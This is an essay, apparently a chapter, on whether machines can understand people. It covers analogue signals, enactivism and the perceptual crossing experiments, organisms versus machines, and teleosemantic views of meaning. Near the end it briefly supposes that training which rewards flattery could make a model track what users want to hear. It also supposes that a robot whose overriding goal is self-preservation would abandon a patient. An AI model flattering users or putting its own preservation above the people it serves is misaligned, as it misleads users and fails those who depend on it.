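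The ability that a mortal computation produces may still be transferable. Nobody can copy the connections in an experienced nurse's brain into a student's, and they would be useless there because no two brains have the same wiring. Yet the student can learn to calm a frightened patient by watching the nurse and being corrected. After a few years both can do it, though their brains are wired differently. What they share therefore can't depend on the exact physical details of either brain, and a machine might be able to share it too.

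The distinction has practical consequences. The nurse's skill took decades to acquire and will be lost when she dies, except for what she has taught others. A company that trains one model to do her job can run many copies of it almost immediately, although every copy will have the same faults.

### How much detail an analogue signal can carry

People sometimes argue that brains differ in kind from computers because brains use continuous quantities. A voltage can take infinitely many values, while a computer stores each number with a limited number of digits. However many digits it uses, it leaves something out, and that may be what makes us good with people.

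Noise limits how much this can matter. In the late 1940s the mathematician Claude Shannon worked out how much information a noisy signal can reliably carry:

C = B log2(1 + S/N)

C is the capacity in bits per second, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. B is the bandwidth, the range of frequencies the signal uses, in hertz. S/N is the power of the signal divided by the power of the noise.

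If a signal has a bandwidth of 1,000 Hz and is 100 times as powerful as the noise, the capacity is 1,000 times the base-2 logarithm of 101, or about 6,700 bits a second. Two thousand measurements a second are enough to describe this signal, which leaves about 3.3 bits for each, enough to distinguish roughly ten voltage levels. Whatever receives the signal can't reliably use more levels than that, even if the voltage can take infinitely many values.

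Even if the signal were a million times as powerful as the noise, the capacity would only triple, to about 20,000 bits a second. A computer that stores each measurement with 16 bits can distinguish 65,536 levels, so its rounding errors would be far smaller than the noise in the first example. Noise may help a brain vary its behaviour, but a computer can add random noise of the same kind.

These figures are illustrative, not measurements of real neurons, and the formula assumes a particular, mathematically simple type of noise. It also applies to one signal at a time, while a brain has many. But adding more noisy signals increases the information without making it infinite. The argument from continuity therefore gives no good reason to think that a brain can do something a large enough digital computer couldn't closely imitate.

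In a chaotic system, tiny differences grow quickly. Suppose differences in a brain's activity doubled every ten milliseconds. An initial error of one part in 65,536 would be as large as the signal itself after sixteen doublings, or 160 milliseconds, so a simulation of your brain would soon stop matching what you do. But noise would have the same effect on the brain itself, so a second run from almost the same state would go differently too. The simulation might still produce things you could well have said, and any of several sensible remarks can help someone who needs comforting.

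Simulating a brain could be possible in principle but still be far too expensive to build. If each of the brain's roughly 86 billion neurons sent one signal like the one above, the total would be about 570 trillion bits a second, not counting any chemistry.

Timing may also distinguish brains from computers. Seth notes that only the order of the steps matters in Turing's definition of computation, so a computation is the same whether it takes a second or a year. In a conversation, that difference matters, and Cao points out that many mental states serve their function only if they occur fast enough. For social ability, this is an engineering problem that faster chips can solve. But if experience depends on events in a brain unfolding at their natural pace, a program that only gets the order right may not have it, however fast it runs.

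The calculation can't settle whether continuity matters to experience. *Differential Functionalism* (2026), which ties experience to physical interactions, describes what would follow if experience strictly required continuity. A system using truly continuous quantities and one using a computer's rounded numbers could be indistinguishable in practice, yet only the first would have experience.

### A network that imitates one neuron

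Artificial neural networks consist of units that add up their inputs and apply a simple rule. The networks are named after biological ones, but each unit is a very rough model of a neuron. Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) measured how rough in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*. They fed complex patterns of input to a detailed computer model of a layer 5 pyramidal cell, a large neuron in the brain's outer layer, or cortex. They then trained artificial networks to predict the cell's response, and needed seven layers to predict it accurately to the millisecond.

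Most of the difficulty came from the cell's branches. One type of receptor lets the branches respond to their inputs in complicated ways, and when the researchers removed it from the model, a much simpler network was enough. *In the Spotlight*, published by ELSC, the Jerusalem brain research centre where the three worked, puts the matching network at about 600 to 900 artificial neurons. If all the cortex's roughly 16 billion neurons were this complicated, which they probably aren't, imitating them would take about 10 to 14 trillion artificial ones.

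This is evidence of a large difference in complexity but not of a difference in kind, because a digital network did learn to imitate a model of the cell. However, that model already ran on a computer, so a computer was bound to be able to imitate it. The network never had to learn what the model left out, such as gases drifting in from neighbouring cells or slow changes in the neuron's own structure.

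A harder test would replace one neuron in a slice of living cortex with a network that receives the neuron's inputs and sends its outputs in real time. Researchers could then see whether the surrounding cells behave differently over several hours. Success with one neuron wouldn't show that all 86 billion in a human brain could be replaced, but failure might reveal which of the jobs Cao describes are essential to the other cells.

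### Experience and ability

Most people who think the material matters are making claims about experience. Seth's article is about whether AI could be conscious, and he defines intelligence separately, as mostly a matter of what a system can do. He therefore allows that a good enough simulation of intelligence may count as the real thing, just as a computer really does play chess. Milinkovic, in research from Estonia, grants that digital systems can become more capable but adds that capability isn't all that matters. Someone could accept everything these writers say about consciousness and still expect a machine to negotiate, persuade and console better than most adults.

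Seth suggests that the material could limit ability too, because some forms of intelligence might depend on biological patterns of organisation that computers can't simulate well enough. If so, machines should stay behind people at some social tasks however much larger and better trained they become. In 2025, judging short videos of people together looked like such a task, though the machines' weaker performance may reflect how engineers built those particular models. But GPT-5, running on ordinary digital chips, moved characters around to change their beliefs more successfully than the people tested, so at least some social abilities don't need neurons.

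If only biological brains can have experience, no digital machine could have a social ability that requires it. Affective empathy does require experience, but someone would have to show that calming a patient or settling a quarrel does too.

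## Whether understanding others requires being alive

A man who has just died is made of almost the same material as he was a minute earlier, but his body has stopped maintaining itself. Some philosophers and biologists think machines can't understand people because they don't maintain themselves in this way, not because they are made of silicon rather than cells. In their view, what matters is whether a thing is now organised so that it has to keep itself in existence and could fail to do so.

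### Autopoiesis and precariousness

A bacterium takes in sugar and other chemicals and uses them to build proteins and fats. The fats go into its membrane, and the membrane holds together the chemicals that make more proteins and fats. In the early 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela named this kind of organisation autopoiesis, from the Greek for "self-making". An autopoietic system continually produces and maintains itself. A car factory isn't autopoietic, because it makes cars while other companies build and repair the factory.

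Living things are also precarious, meaning that they can fail and die. More exactly, *Participatory Sense-Making* (De Jaegher and Di Paolo, 2007) defines a system as precarious if the processes that make it up would run down without the organisation they belong to, even if their physical surroundings stayed the same. If you break open a bacterium in warm, sugary water, its chemistry soon stops, even though the water is still warm and sugary. A language model saved on a disk doesn't run down in this way.

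### The enactive argument

Enactivism is a school of cognitive science that grew out of work by Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch, published in 1991. It holds that cognition is something a living body does in its surroundings, not the building of an accurate picture inside the head. An enactive case against machines understanding people runs like this:

1. Living things have to keep themselves in existence, so things can matter to them.
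2. Making sense of a situation means responding to it in the light of what matters to you.
3. Understanding other people means making sense of things together with them.
4. Machines don't have to keep themselves in existence, so nothing matters to them.
5. So machines take no part in understanding other people.

The philosopher Hans Jonas defended the idea behind premise 1 in 1966. Thompson and Ezequiel Di Paolo have developed it together with premise 2, which enactivists call sense-making. Premise 3 comes from Hanne De Jaegher and Di Paolo. Their 2007 paper is about people and doesn't discuss chatbots. But Di Paolo has argued elsewhere that ordinary robots have no concerns of their own, because their designers choose their goals and the robots lose nothing by failing to reach them.

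The argument has a gap because premise 1 is only that having to stay alive is enough for things to matter, while premise 4 depends on nothing else being enough. Someone could accept everything enactivists say about bacteria and still think that things might come to matter to a machine in another way.

### Whether staying alive makes things matter

Sugar can be good for a bacterium without mattering to it, just as oil is good for an engine and nobody thinks the oil matters *to* the engine. A bacterium is also precarious, meaning that it has to keep itself going or it will die, but this doesn't obviously make sugar matter to it either. A candle flame keeps itself going by melting the wax that feeds it, and a draught can put it out, yet the draught doesn't matter to the flame.

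Di Paolo identified a version of this problem in 2005. Self-production alone separates existing from not existing, but it doesn't explain how things can go better or worse for a creature that is still alive. He therefore added adaptivity, a system's ability to register that it is drifting towards a limit and act to avoid it. A bacterium that swims away from a poison has this ability, unlike the flame. A robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its dock when its battery runs low does something similar, but it isn't precarious in the enactive sense, because it doesn't fall apart if the battery goes flat.

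The two conditions explain fairly well what makes something good or bad for a creature, but they are a less convincing account of how a missed promotion matters to a friend. A woman whose sister seats her at the far table at a wedding, for example, is in no danger. De Jaegher and Di Paolo allow for such cases by saying that people have several identities to maintain, including social roles, so an employee who is sacked loses one identity but stays alive. This is sensible, but it makes premise 4 harder to defend, because a machine might also have a role to lose.

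Premise 2 has a related difficulty. A dying man who has stopped caring whether he lives may still understand exactly why his daughter is frightened. An enactivist can correctly reply that his body is still regulating itself, but it is hard to see how regulating his blood sugar helps him understand her.

### Making sense together

De Jaegher and Di Paolo think that most research on social cognition starts from the wrong kind of case. Theory-theory and simulation theory both describe one person working out what is in another's head, like the man in Hitchcock's *Rear Window* who watches his neighbours from his flat. Ordinary social life involves two people who affect each other, and their interaction can take a course that neither chose.

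One of their examples is two people who meet in a narrow corridor. Both step to the same side, then both step back. Each wants to end the encounter, but their attempts to end it keep it going. Another example is a conversation over a video link with a delay. One speaker praises a presentation, hears a pause, takes it for disagreement and adds "if you're into that kind of work". The other speaker, who may have liked the presentation just as much, goes along with the cooler opinion, so the delay has changed what both of them say about it.

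In what De Jaegher and Di Paolo call participatory sense-making, people coordinate their sense-making as they interact, and can reach meanings that neither would have reached alone. They cite a 1985 experiment in which babies and mothers interacted through a pair of television screens. When the researchers replaced the live picture of the mothers with a recording from earlier in the same session, the babies became upset. The mothers' faces were just as expressive, but they were no longer responding to the babies.

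These examples show that interaction matters a great deal to understanding, but premise 3 is the stronger claim that understanding consists in interaction. *Enactive Intersubjectivity* comes close to this claim, holding that social understanding arises in the moment-to-moment interaction of two subjects and not in one person's theorising or simulating. That can't be the whole truth, since a biographer may understand a woman who died before he was born. De Jaegher and Di Paolo take a more careful view, accepting that a theory of social understanding should include watching from outside. They describe a range of cases, from sense-making that other people barely influence to sense-making that is fully shared. On their view, a machine could be unable to take part in the shared cases and still understand people as the biographer does.

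Even in the shared cases, the argument depends largely on a definition. De Jaegher and Di Paolo count an interaction as social only if both parties remain autonomous. If a dancer gives up her autonomy and lets her partner move her about, he might as well be carrying a doll. A chatbot that agrees with whatever its user says is rather like the doll. But if a machine argues back and changes the user's mind, calling it a tool doesn't identify anything it failed to do.

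If machines can't make sense of things with people, and this affects how well they do, they should do badly in live conversation. But in typed conversations, GPT-4.5 seemed more human than the real people it played against, and Claude raised more money than professional canvassers. An enactivist can reply that De Jaegher and Di Paolo were writing about face-to-face encounters, where nobody has run a good comparison. However, *From participatory sense-making to language* (Cuffari, Di Paolo and De Jaegher, 2014) treats the use of language as social sense-making too, so enactivists can't easily set typed conversation aside.

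### The perceptual crossing experiment

The best-known experimental support for the enactive view comes from *Perceptual interactions in a minimalist virtual environment* (2009), by Malika Auvray, Charles Lenay and John Stewart. They tested whether two people could recognise each other with almost none of the usual cues.

*Minimalist approach to perceptual interactions* (Lenay and Stewart, 2012) describes the design. Ten pairs of people took part, blindfolded, with the members of each pair in separate rooms. Each player used a mouse to move along an invisible line 600 pixels long, whose ends joined to form a loop. Whenever a player's position overlapped with an object, pins pressed against a finger on their free hand. The pins were either up or down, so every object felt the same.

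Each player could meet three things, all four pixels wide:

- the other player;
- a fixed object;
- a copy that stayed 50 pixels from the other player and made exactly the same movements.

The copy differed from the real player in one respect. When Ana touched Ben, both felt it, but when she touched his copy, only she did. *Embodied Rationality Through Game Theoretic Glasses* compares the first case to two people looking into each other's eyes and the second to looking at someone who is looking away.

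The players had to click whenever they thought they had met their partner. The last column of the table gives each object's share of the clicks divided by its share of the contacts.

| Object | Contacts (%) | Clicks (%) | Clicks ÷ contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other player | 52 | 66 | 1.26 |
| Moving copy | 15 | 23 | 1.51 |
| Fixed object | 33 | 11 | 0.33 |

Two-thirds of the clicks were right, mostly because the players met each other more than three times as often as they met the copies. A touch from the copy was at least as likely to lead to a click as a touch from the partner, so although the players could tell moving things from fixed ones, they could not tell a person from the copy.

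This happened because of how people explore by touch. A player who feels something and then loses it turns round to find it again. If Ana and Ben cross, both feel the contact and turn back, so they keep meeting. If Ana crosses Ben's copy, Ben feels nothing and moves on, and his copy moves with him. The players' movements kept them together before either knew they had found the other.

Critics answered that this isn't yet social understanding. *Embodied social interaction constitutes social cognition in pairs of humans* (Froese, Iizuka and Ikegami, 2014) reports their objection that a device clicking at random moments would have had much the same success, because the players spent so much of their time in contact. The interaction put each player in the right place, but the players still had to make the judgement themselves, and they didn't do it very well.

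Lenay and Stewart tried to show that individuals could learn from the interaction. They gave each kind of object its own sound, such as a bicycle bell or a lorry's horn, and asked 20 players afterwards which sound belonged to their partner. The players were right 78 per cent of the time over four sessions and 85 per cent in the last. But as Froese and colleagues point out, the players may just have noticed which moving sound they heard most often.

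Froese and colleagues went back to touch alone and told 17 pairs to help each other, with points for correct clicks and penalties for wrong ones. The median player's clicks were 92 per cent accurate. This time the players could partly tell their partner from the copy, since a touch from the partner was nearly twice as likely to lead to a click as a touch from the copy. Cooperation may explain the improvement, but the scoring also changed and each player could click only once per trial.

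In 131 of the 255 trials both players clicked correctly, compared with about 112 if their successes had been unrelated. Some pairs may have been better than others, which would also produce extra joint successes. The timing is stronger evidence that their successes were related, because the two clicks often came within two seconds of each other although neither player could feel the other's click. Players also reported the clearest sense of their partner's presence when both had clicked correctly. *The Feeling Is Mutual*, a later study with a similar design, also found that this sense was clearest when players recognized each other.

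This evidence concerns detecting that someone is there, which is much simpler than knowing why she is angry, so it can't show that an onlooker fails to understand what he sees. It does show that a pair can succeed at a task that neither member could do by judgement alone. This complicates testing machines in conversation. A good chat may owe much of its success to the person overlooking odd remarks and steering back to the subject, and a transcript doesn't show how much each side contributed.

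### Artificial partners

If interaction contributes so much to understanding others, does the other party have to be alive? Deschamps, Lenay and colleagues (2017), in *L'engagement mutuel comme condition de succès d'un test de Turing non-verbal*, used perceptual crossing as a Turing test. In one-minute trials, 54 students interacted with either another student or a robot, which was a simple program moving along the line, and then said which they thought they had met.

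The simplest robots swung steadily from side to side. The intermediate ones varied their speed and range, and the most complex ones also stopped at random. Students said "human" more often for humans than for robots, but the gap shrank from 39 percentage points with the simple robots to 31 with the intermediate ones and 13 with the complex ones.

Some robots moved only when a student touched them, while others did not respond to the student at all. Among the simple robots, students were *less* likely to take the responsive ones for human, probably because those robots reacted the same way every time. Students tended to answer "human" when the contacts were irregular and the two parties lost and found each other several times. Students also improved with practice. Both members of a human pair recognised each other in 45 per cent of their trials overall and 58 per cent in the second half, so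 students might have identified the complex robots in a longer test.

In *A Minimal Turing Test*, Barone, Bedia and Gomila (2020) propose that people feel they are interacting when signals from their own bodies and their partner's movements fit together within a very short time. If so, a partner needs good timing, but nothing in the proposal obviously requires it to be alive.

Simulations support the same conclusion. Di Paolo, Rohde and Iizuka, in *Sensitivity to social contingency or stability of interaction?*, modelled perceptual crossing with simulated agents, and Froese and colleagues count such models as support for the original explanation. The agents had no metabolism and nothing at stake. An enactivist may be right that they coordinated without making sense of anything, but then perceptual crossing supports only the claim that interaction matters, not the claim that both parties must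 have something at stake.

### Whether organisms are machines

Premise 4 assumes a deep difference between machines and living things. Nicholson (2013), in *Organisms*, accepts that both work towards ends but argues that a machine serves the purposes of its maker or user, while an organism acts on its own behalf. In an example he borrows from Peter McLaughlin, an elephant's heart pumps blood for the good of the elephant, whereas the pump in an air conditioner helps the air conditioner work for the good of its owner.

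Organisms also differ from machines in that their parts produce and maintain one another, whereas people make a machine's parts before assembling them and replace them when they wear out. An organism can serve others and still have ends of its own. A guide dog works for her owner, but she also digests her food and heals her own cuts, so she has ends besides his. Today's language models don't seem to have ends of this kind, since they depend on engineers for power, repairs and replacement chips.

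The biologist Johannes Jaeger and his colleagues argue that an algorithm solves a problem someone has already defined, while an organism first has to pick out what is relevant from a world that doesn't come divided into problems. They say an organism can do this because it has to stay alive, and they conclude that no algorithm can fully capture this ability.

If they are right, machines should do worst when nobody tells them what to attend to. GPT-5's need for reminders on SimpleToM fits this prediction fairly well. But language models routinely pick out the one important detail in a long, rambling message, although no programmer listed such details in advance. Jaeger can answer that people had already marked what was relevant when they wrote the training text. That may explain where the ability came from, but the model can still apply it to new messages.

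Others reject the contrast between organisms and machines. Bongard and Levin (2021) concede part of Nicholson's case in the title of their paper, *Living Things Are Not (20th Century) Machines*, but only for the machines of the last century. In *Living Things Are Not Machines (Also, They Totally Are)*, Levin (2025) complains that people who contrast life with machines rarely say whether they mean old machines, current ones or anything engineers could ever build. He also asks what they would say about cyborgs and other mixtures of the natural and the engineered. He and Bongard have worked on one such mixture, small moving bodies that a computer designed and biologists assembled from frog cells.

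For Levin, "machine" describes a way of looking at something. It is useful for a surgeon setting a bone to treat your body as a mechanism, and for a psychoanalyst to treat you as an agent in search of meaning. He thinks only experiments can show how much agency a system has, whether it is living or not. Levin and Watson (2025), in *Machines All the Way Up and Cognition All the Way Down*, add that cells solve problems together in ways that don't look machine-like, but through chemical and electrical events that biologists usually describe in mechanical terms.

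Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, goes further and argues that life is itself a form of computation. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could reproduce by carrying instructions for building itself along with the means to read and copy them, much as cells do with DNA. In 2024 Agüera y Arcas and his colleagues reported that when short random programs could overwrite one another, programs that copied themselves eventually appeared. But people powered and repaired the computers these programs ran on. The programs reproduced without maintaining what they depended on, and that maintenance is the part of life enactivists care about.

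These replies give reason to doubt that machines could never be organised like living things. But Nicholson still seems right that today's chatbots aren't organised this way.

### Machines that must maintain themselves

Engineers could try to build machines that have something to lose, if that is what machines lack. Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio propose this in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019). They note that researchers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals but don't ask whose goals they are. In their view, an intelligent agent's overriding goal should be to preserve itself. Living things do this through homeostasis, the process of keeping conditions such as temperature within safe limits.

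According to Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*, Man and Damasio regard feelings as signals that something needs repair, so a robot that can't be harmed has no use for them. They suggest that soft materials could give a robot a vulnerable body, and that deep learning could help it interpret its own condition. Such a robot might feel a tear in its skin, connect it with the sharp edge it just brushed against, and avoid sharp edges in future.

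Under this proposal, current machines lack something important, but future machines could have it. Whether the robot would satisfy an enactivist depends on how it was built. If its "health" were just a number that its programmers told it to keep high, the goal would still belong to the programmers. If its body really wore out and it had to find materials and rebuild its own parts, it would come much closer to Nicholson's description of an organism. A robot that only notices damage and drives to a workshop is somewhere in between, although people also rely on others for repair when they go to hospital.

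Having something at stake wouldn't be enough to make the robot good with people, since even a bacterium has its life at stake and it doesn't understand anyone. A robot that had learned to protect its skin might know something about injury, but it would still have to learn about grief and embarrassment, probably from the same books and conversations that language models learn from.

Researchers could test whether having something to lose adds to social ability by giving two robots the same language model and the same experience of people. One robot would look after a body that could fail, while technicians kept the other's identical body in perfect repair. If the vulnerable robot became better at noticing that a patient was hiding pain, that would support premise 2. If the two did equally well, having something to lose would seem to be one route to social ability among others.

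People might also take a vulnerable robot's sympathy more seriously, because the robot could risk damage by staying with a patient, as a nurse risks infection. But a robot whose overriding goal was self-preservation would have a reason to leave.

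## Whether an evolved mind differs in principle from a designed one

Some philosophers think the difference in origin between an evolved mind and a designed one matters however good the machine becomes. People inherited their ability to read a face or settle a quarrel from ancestors who left more descendants than their rivals did. A robot that mended its own skin and kept away from sharp edges would have something to lose, but engineers would still have built it. If these philosophers are right, the difference is one of principle, because no later improvement to a machine can change how it came to exist.

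### Beds and trees

In *Physics*, Aristotle divides things into those that exist by nature and those that exist from other causes, such as craft. A plant or an animal has a source of change and rest within itself. A bed has such a source only because it is made of wood. Aristotle cites Antiphon's point that if you planted a bed and the rotting wood sent up a shoot, the shoot would be wood, not a bed. He adds that humans, unlike beds, are born from their own kind.

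Aristotle also considers a doctor who cures himself. The source of the cure is inside the patient, but only because this patient happens to be a doctor. He would presumably have said the same of a robot that repairs itself, since someone installed its repair program and could have left it out.

His contrast combines a difference in how a thing keeps itself going, which enactivists call autopoiesis, with a difference in how it came to exist. The two usually go together, but they needn't. If a laboratory assembled an acorn molecule by molecule and it grew into an oak, the tree would have an inner source of growth but a designed origin.

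### Design without a designer

For centuries many people took how well eyes are suited to seeing as evidence of a designer. In 1859 Charles Darwin explained how eyes could become so well suited without one. Individuals vary, their offspring tend to inherit the variations, and some variations help individuals leave more offspring. Over many generations the helpful variations accumulate, and the result looks designed.

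In *Darwin's "strange inversion of reasoning"*, Dennett quotes a critic from 1868 who found it absurd that a perfect and beautiful machine could come about without anyone knowing how to make it. Dennett thinks the critic described Darwin's discovery accurately. He credits Turing with a similar discovery, that a machine can compute perfectly without knowing what arithmetic is.

Selection also shapes things that people make, so the line between evolved and designed is hard to draw.

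| | Who chose the aim | Where the details came from | Does it reproduce? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf | Nobody | Inherited variation and natural selection | Yes |
| Sheepdog | Partly breeders | Inherited variation and breeders' choices | Yes |
| Thompson's evolved circuit | Thompson | Random changes, with the best versions kept | No |
| Language model | Its developers | Many small adjustments that reduced its errors | No |
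| Pocket calculator | Its engineers | The engineers' plans | No |

A sheepdog counts as natural under Aristotle's test, because dogs are born from dogs. But a collie crouches and stares at sheep largely because shepherds bred from dogs that did so. The shepherds chose the behavior without knowing anything about the genes that produced it.

In a 1996 experiment, Adrian Thompson used a program to evolve a circuit that could tell a low tone from a high one, without anyone designing the circuit. The program set a hundred cells of a chip at random, tested how well each arrangement did the task, and bred new arrangements from the best. After a few thousand generations the circuit worked, although Thompson couldn't fully explain how. His evolved chips relied on quirks of their hardware. In this one, some cells had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet the circuit did worse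 when he fixed their values.

Developers of a language model choose the training text, the measure of error and the general plan of the network, but they don't set its parameters by hand. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) compares training to natural selection, because a network starts with random parameters and training strengthens the patterns that reduce error. It adds that this selection is strongly directed. A mutation in a wolf occurs whether or not it would help the wolf, while training software calculates which way to adjust each parameter to reduce error.

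The word "designed" therefore fits a calculator much better than it fits a language model. Still, one clear difference is that nobody chose an aim for the wolf, and the case for a difference in principle depends on this.

### Purposes that come from history

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping is its function. In the 1970s, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that the function of X is Z if Z results from X's being there and X is there because it does Z. On this account, pumping is the heart's function because it explains why hearts are there, while the noise doesn't. Philosophers use the term "etiological function" for a function fixed by the history that explains why a thing exists.

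Wright's formula counts too many things as functions. Suppose a man grips a live electric pole and the current stops him from letting go. His grip is there because it lets the current through, so the formula implies that letting the current through is its function. Wright later added that the result must be good, which for products of natural selection means adaptive.

Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, defends a more detailed version. Roughly, an item can get what she calls a proper function in two ways. It may be a copy of earlier items that did a certain job, and exist partly because they did it, as a heart does. Or it may be made by something that has its own job to do and normally does it by making such items. She thinks ordinary tools have proper functions too.

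Millikan's account explains how things can fail. A can opener that no longer opens cans is still for opening cans, and a diseased heart is still for pumping. If a thing's function were only what it can do now, neither would be defective. Robert Cummins instead defines a part's function as what it contributes to a larger system. Clouds then have the function of producing rain in the water cycle, but Millikan replies that in another sense they have no function, because they have no purpose.

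She also uses functions to explain intentionality, the property of being about something. Many animals, from fish to humans, are very sensitive to shapes that are symmetrical about a vertical line. The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg suggested that this is because, in the wild, such a shape is usually another animal facing you. If he is right, the function of the mechanism that detects these shapes is to signal, roughly, that someone is looking at you, and its signal is wrong when it responds to the front of a church. Theories that explain meaning through functions are called teleosemantic.

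Searle distinguishes original intentionality from derived intentionality. The word "milk" on a shopping list is about milk only because people use it that way, so its meaning is derived. Your thought that the milk has run out doesn't need anyone to interpret it, so its meaning is original. In his Chinese room argument, Searle treats a computer's symbols like the words on the list.

These ideas can be combined into an argument that origin matters:

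1. What a state of mind is about depends on what the state is for.
2. What something is for depends on the history that explains why it exists.
3. Natural selection gave human states of mind their functions without anyone intending it, so their meaning is original.
4. A machine's states have functions only because people made or used the machine for something, so their meaning is derived.
5. So a machine's states are about people only in a borrowed sense.

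Suppose a nurse and a hospital chatbot both work out that a patient is afraid of the anaesthetic. If the argument is sound, the nurse has a belief about the patient's fear, while the chatbot's state is about that fear only in the way that his medical chart might be.

Searle and Millikan would each reject part of this. Searle traces meaning to the causal powers of the brain, not to its history. Millikan thinks an artefact can have a proper function just as an organ can. But the two views combined make a stronger case against designed minds than either does alone, because the combination gives a reason why origin should matter.

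### The coin machine and the survival robot

Dennett attacks the distinction between original and derived meaning. He imagines an American drinks machine that goes into a state, Q, when someone puts in a quarter. A metal slug sometimes produces Q too, which counts as a mistake only because the owners use the machine to detect quarters. Someone then moves the machine to Panama, where the quarter-balboa coin was for years the same as a US quarter in weight, thickness, diameter and metal. If the new owner chose the machine to accept those coins, Q now means "quarter-balboa", and going into Q for a US quarter is a mistake, even though nothing inside the machine has changed.

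Searle could accept all of this, because a drinks machine has only derived meaning, but he would deny that people are like the machine. Dennett uses his next example to challenge that denial.

Suppose you have yourself put to sleep in a capsule until 2401, with a robot built around the capsule to protect it. The robot has to find energy, foresee danger, and decide whether to cooperate with other robots that have the same job. Another robot might persuade it to give up on you. Because you built it to keep you alive, all its goals derive from yours. But the biologist Richard Dawkins described living things as survival machines for their genes. If he is right, Dennett argues, we are to our genes what the robot is to you, and our own meaning is derived too.

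One reply is that meaning can be borrowed only from something that has it. The robot's designer had plans for it, but genes are molecules and have no plans. Defenders of teleosemantics make a related point. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a theory of original intentionality would be circular if it relied on anyone's intentions, so it has to start from a process that has none, such as natural selection.

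This reply seems right, and it saves premise 3. But it doesn't explain why an unintended purpose should be better than an intended one. To decide whether to trust a rival, the robot has to predict what the rival will do, wherever the robot's own goals came from. Dennett has given a good reason to doubt that derived meaning is inferior, though he hasn't shown that our meaning is derived in the way the robot's is.

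The philosopher Fred Dretske thought an artefact couldn't have original meaning when it was created but could acquire it by learning, since its own successes and failures would give its states functions that no engineer had assigned. Fodor objected that nothing marks the end of the learning period, so any line between learning what a state means and using it wrongly is arbitrary. This is a real difficulty, but it applies equally to a child learning whom to trust.

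### What training selects for

If learning can give a machine's states functions of their own, premise 4 is doubtful, because language models get almost all their abilities from training. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* argues that training is a form of selection in the relevant sense. Settings that reduce error survive, much as traits that help an animal reproduce do. Unlike mutations, the changes made in training aren't random, but both processes create a clear difference between working normally and going wrong. Millikan's rough definition supports this, since it doesn't mention randomness.

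The functions that training gives a model are harder to identify. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Coelho Mollo and Millière explain that, on most theories of meaning, a state must carry information that the system uses, and a history of selection or learning must have given it the job of carrying that information. The first stage of a language model's training rewards it for predicting text, so a unit that becomes active when a character is angry might have the job of predicting words such as "slammed" rather than tracking anger. According to *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024), Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that this stage alone connects a model to the world in the right way.

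*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* answers that keeping track of the world may be a means of predicting words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar case in biology, in which a gene changes an antelope's blood so that it takes up more oxygen. The antelope can then reach higher ground, find richer pasture and leave more offspring. Natural selection favours the gene for every step in this chain. In the same way, training could favour a unit both because it tracks anger and because it thereby predicts the next word. It is unclear, for animals as well as machines, which step fixes the meaning.

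If human raters in later training check whether answers are true, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest, the model may acquire functions that concern the world and not just text. But if the raters reward flattery, a state in the model might acquire the function of registering what the user would like to hear rather than how he feels. If teleosemantics is true, training a model to flatter could change what its states are about as well as how it behaves.

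The method of training may also matter. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that systems are agents if they are trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards results, but not if they are trained only on examples of correct answers. He reasons that only reinforcement learning takes account of what an output is useful for. Most chat models have had both kinds of training, so his argument gives some support for treating them as agents.

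*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) proposes that an AI system's function depends on what people design, deploy or use it for, not on its training history. A chatbot deployed to answer factual questions has that function, even if its developers trained it to predict text. Its parts get their functions by contributing to the system's function, whether or not anyone knows about them. Roman concrete, for example, lasts unusually well in seawater because some of its minerals form plates that resist cracking. On this view, forming the plates was the minerals' function, even though the Romans couldn't have known about them.

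On this account a machine's meaning is derived after all, and it can change as it did in Panama. Suppose a charity uses a model to comfort people, and one of the model's units helps by becoming active when a user sounds lonely. The unit's function there is to track loneliness. If a company uses the same model only to correct spelling, the same unit has no function and presumably represents nothing.

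The proposal has a practical advantage, because researchers who look inside models mostly want to know how the parts contribute to present tasks and why they fail. But this doesn't show that training gives a model no functions. Millikan (2021) thinks it is pointless to argue over which analysis of function is correct, and that we should instead ask what each notion is useful for. If she is right, a trained network can have one function because of its training and another because of its users. Premise 4, that a machine's functions come *only* from people's intentions, is then false.

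### Designers who evolved

Designers are themselves products of natural selection, so perhaps nothing they make is outside nature. We call a beaver's dam natural, although the beaver cuts down trees to build it. Animals also made language models, though through many more steps.

Millikan's definition allows a thing to get its function indirectly. An octopus has mechanisms that natural selection favoured because they produce camouflage. The pattern on its skin may match a patch of seabed that no octopus has lain on before, but it still gets its function from those mechanisms. In the same way, an engineer's intentions might get their functions from evolved mechanisms in her brain, and her machine might get its function from her intentions.

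A defender of the argument can reply that people often want things that natural selection wouldn't favour. Someone who designs a contraceptive, for example, gives it a purpose that does nothing to spread her genes. That is true, but people also form beliefs that natural selection never favoured. Seeing your aunt's face when someone brought her lilies may have led you to believe that she dislikes them. Natural selection favoured the ways of learning about people that produced this belief, not the belief itself. If the belief is nevertheless about your aunt, then a state can be about someone without having been selected directly.

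So an indirect origin doesn't make a machine's meaning inferior. Anyone who defends a difference in principle between evolved and designed minds has to say that the machine's meaning is inferior because another person's intention helped produce it. But people also shape one another's minds on purpose. A mother who explains to her son that his friend is jealous intends him to see the friend differently, and nobody would say that this makes his new belief merely borrowed.

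### Whether people learn to read minds

Premise 3 assumes that natural selection gave people their understanding of one another. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes thinks much of it comes from culture instead. In 2014 she and Chris Frith compared mindreading, another name for theory of mind, with reading print. Writing is only a few thousand years old, too recent for genes specifically for reading to have evolved. Yet most literate adults read quickly and without effort, and part of the brain becomes specialised for it. They learned to read from other people, using older abilities such as vision and speech.

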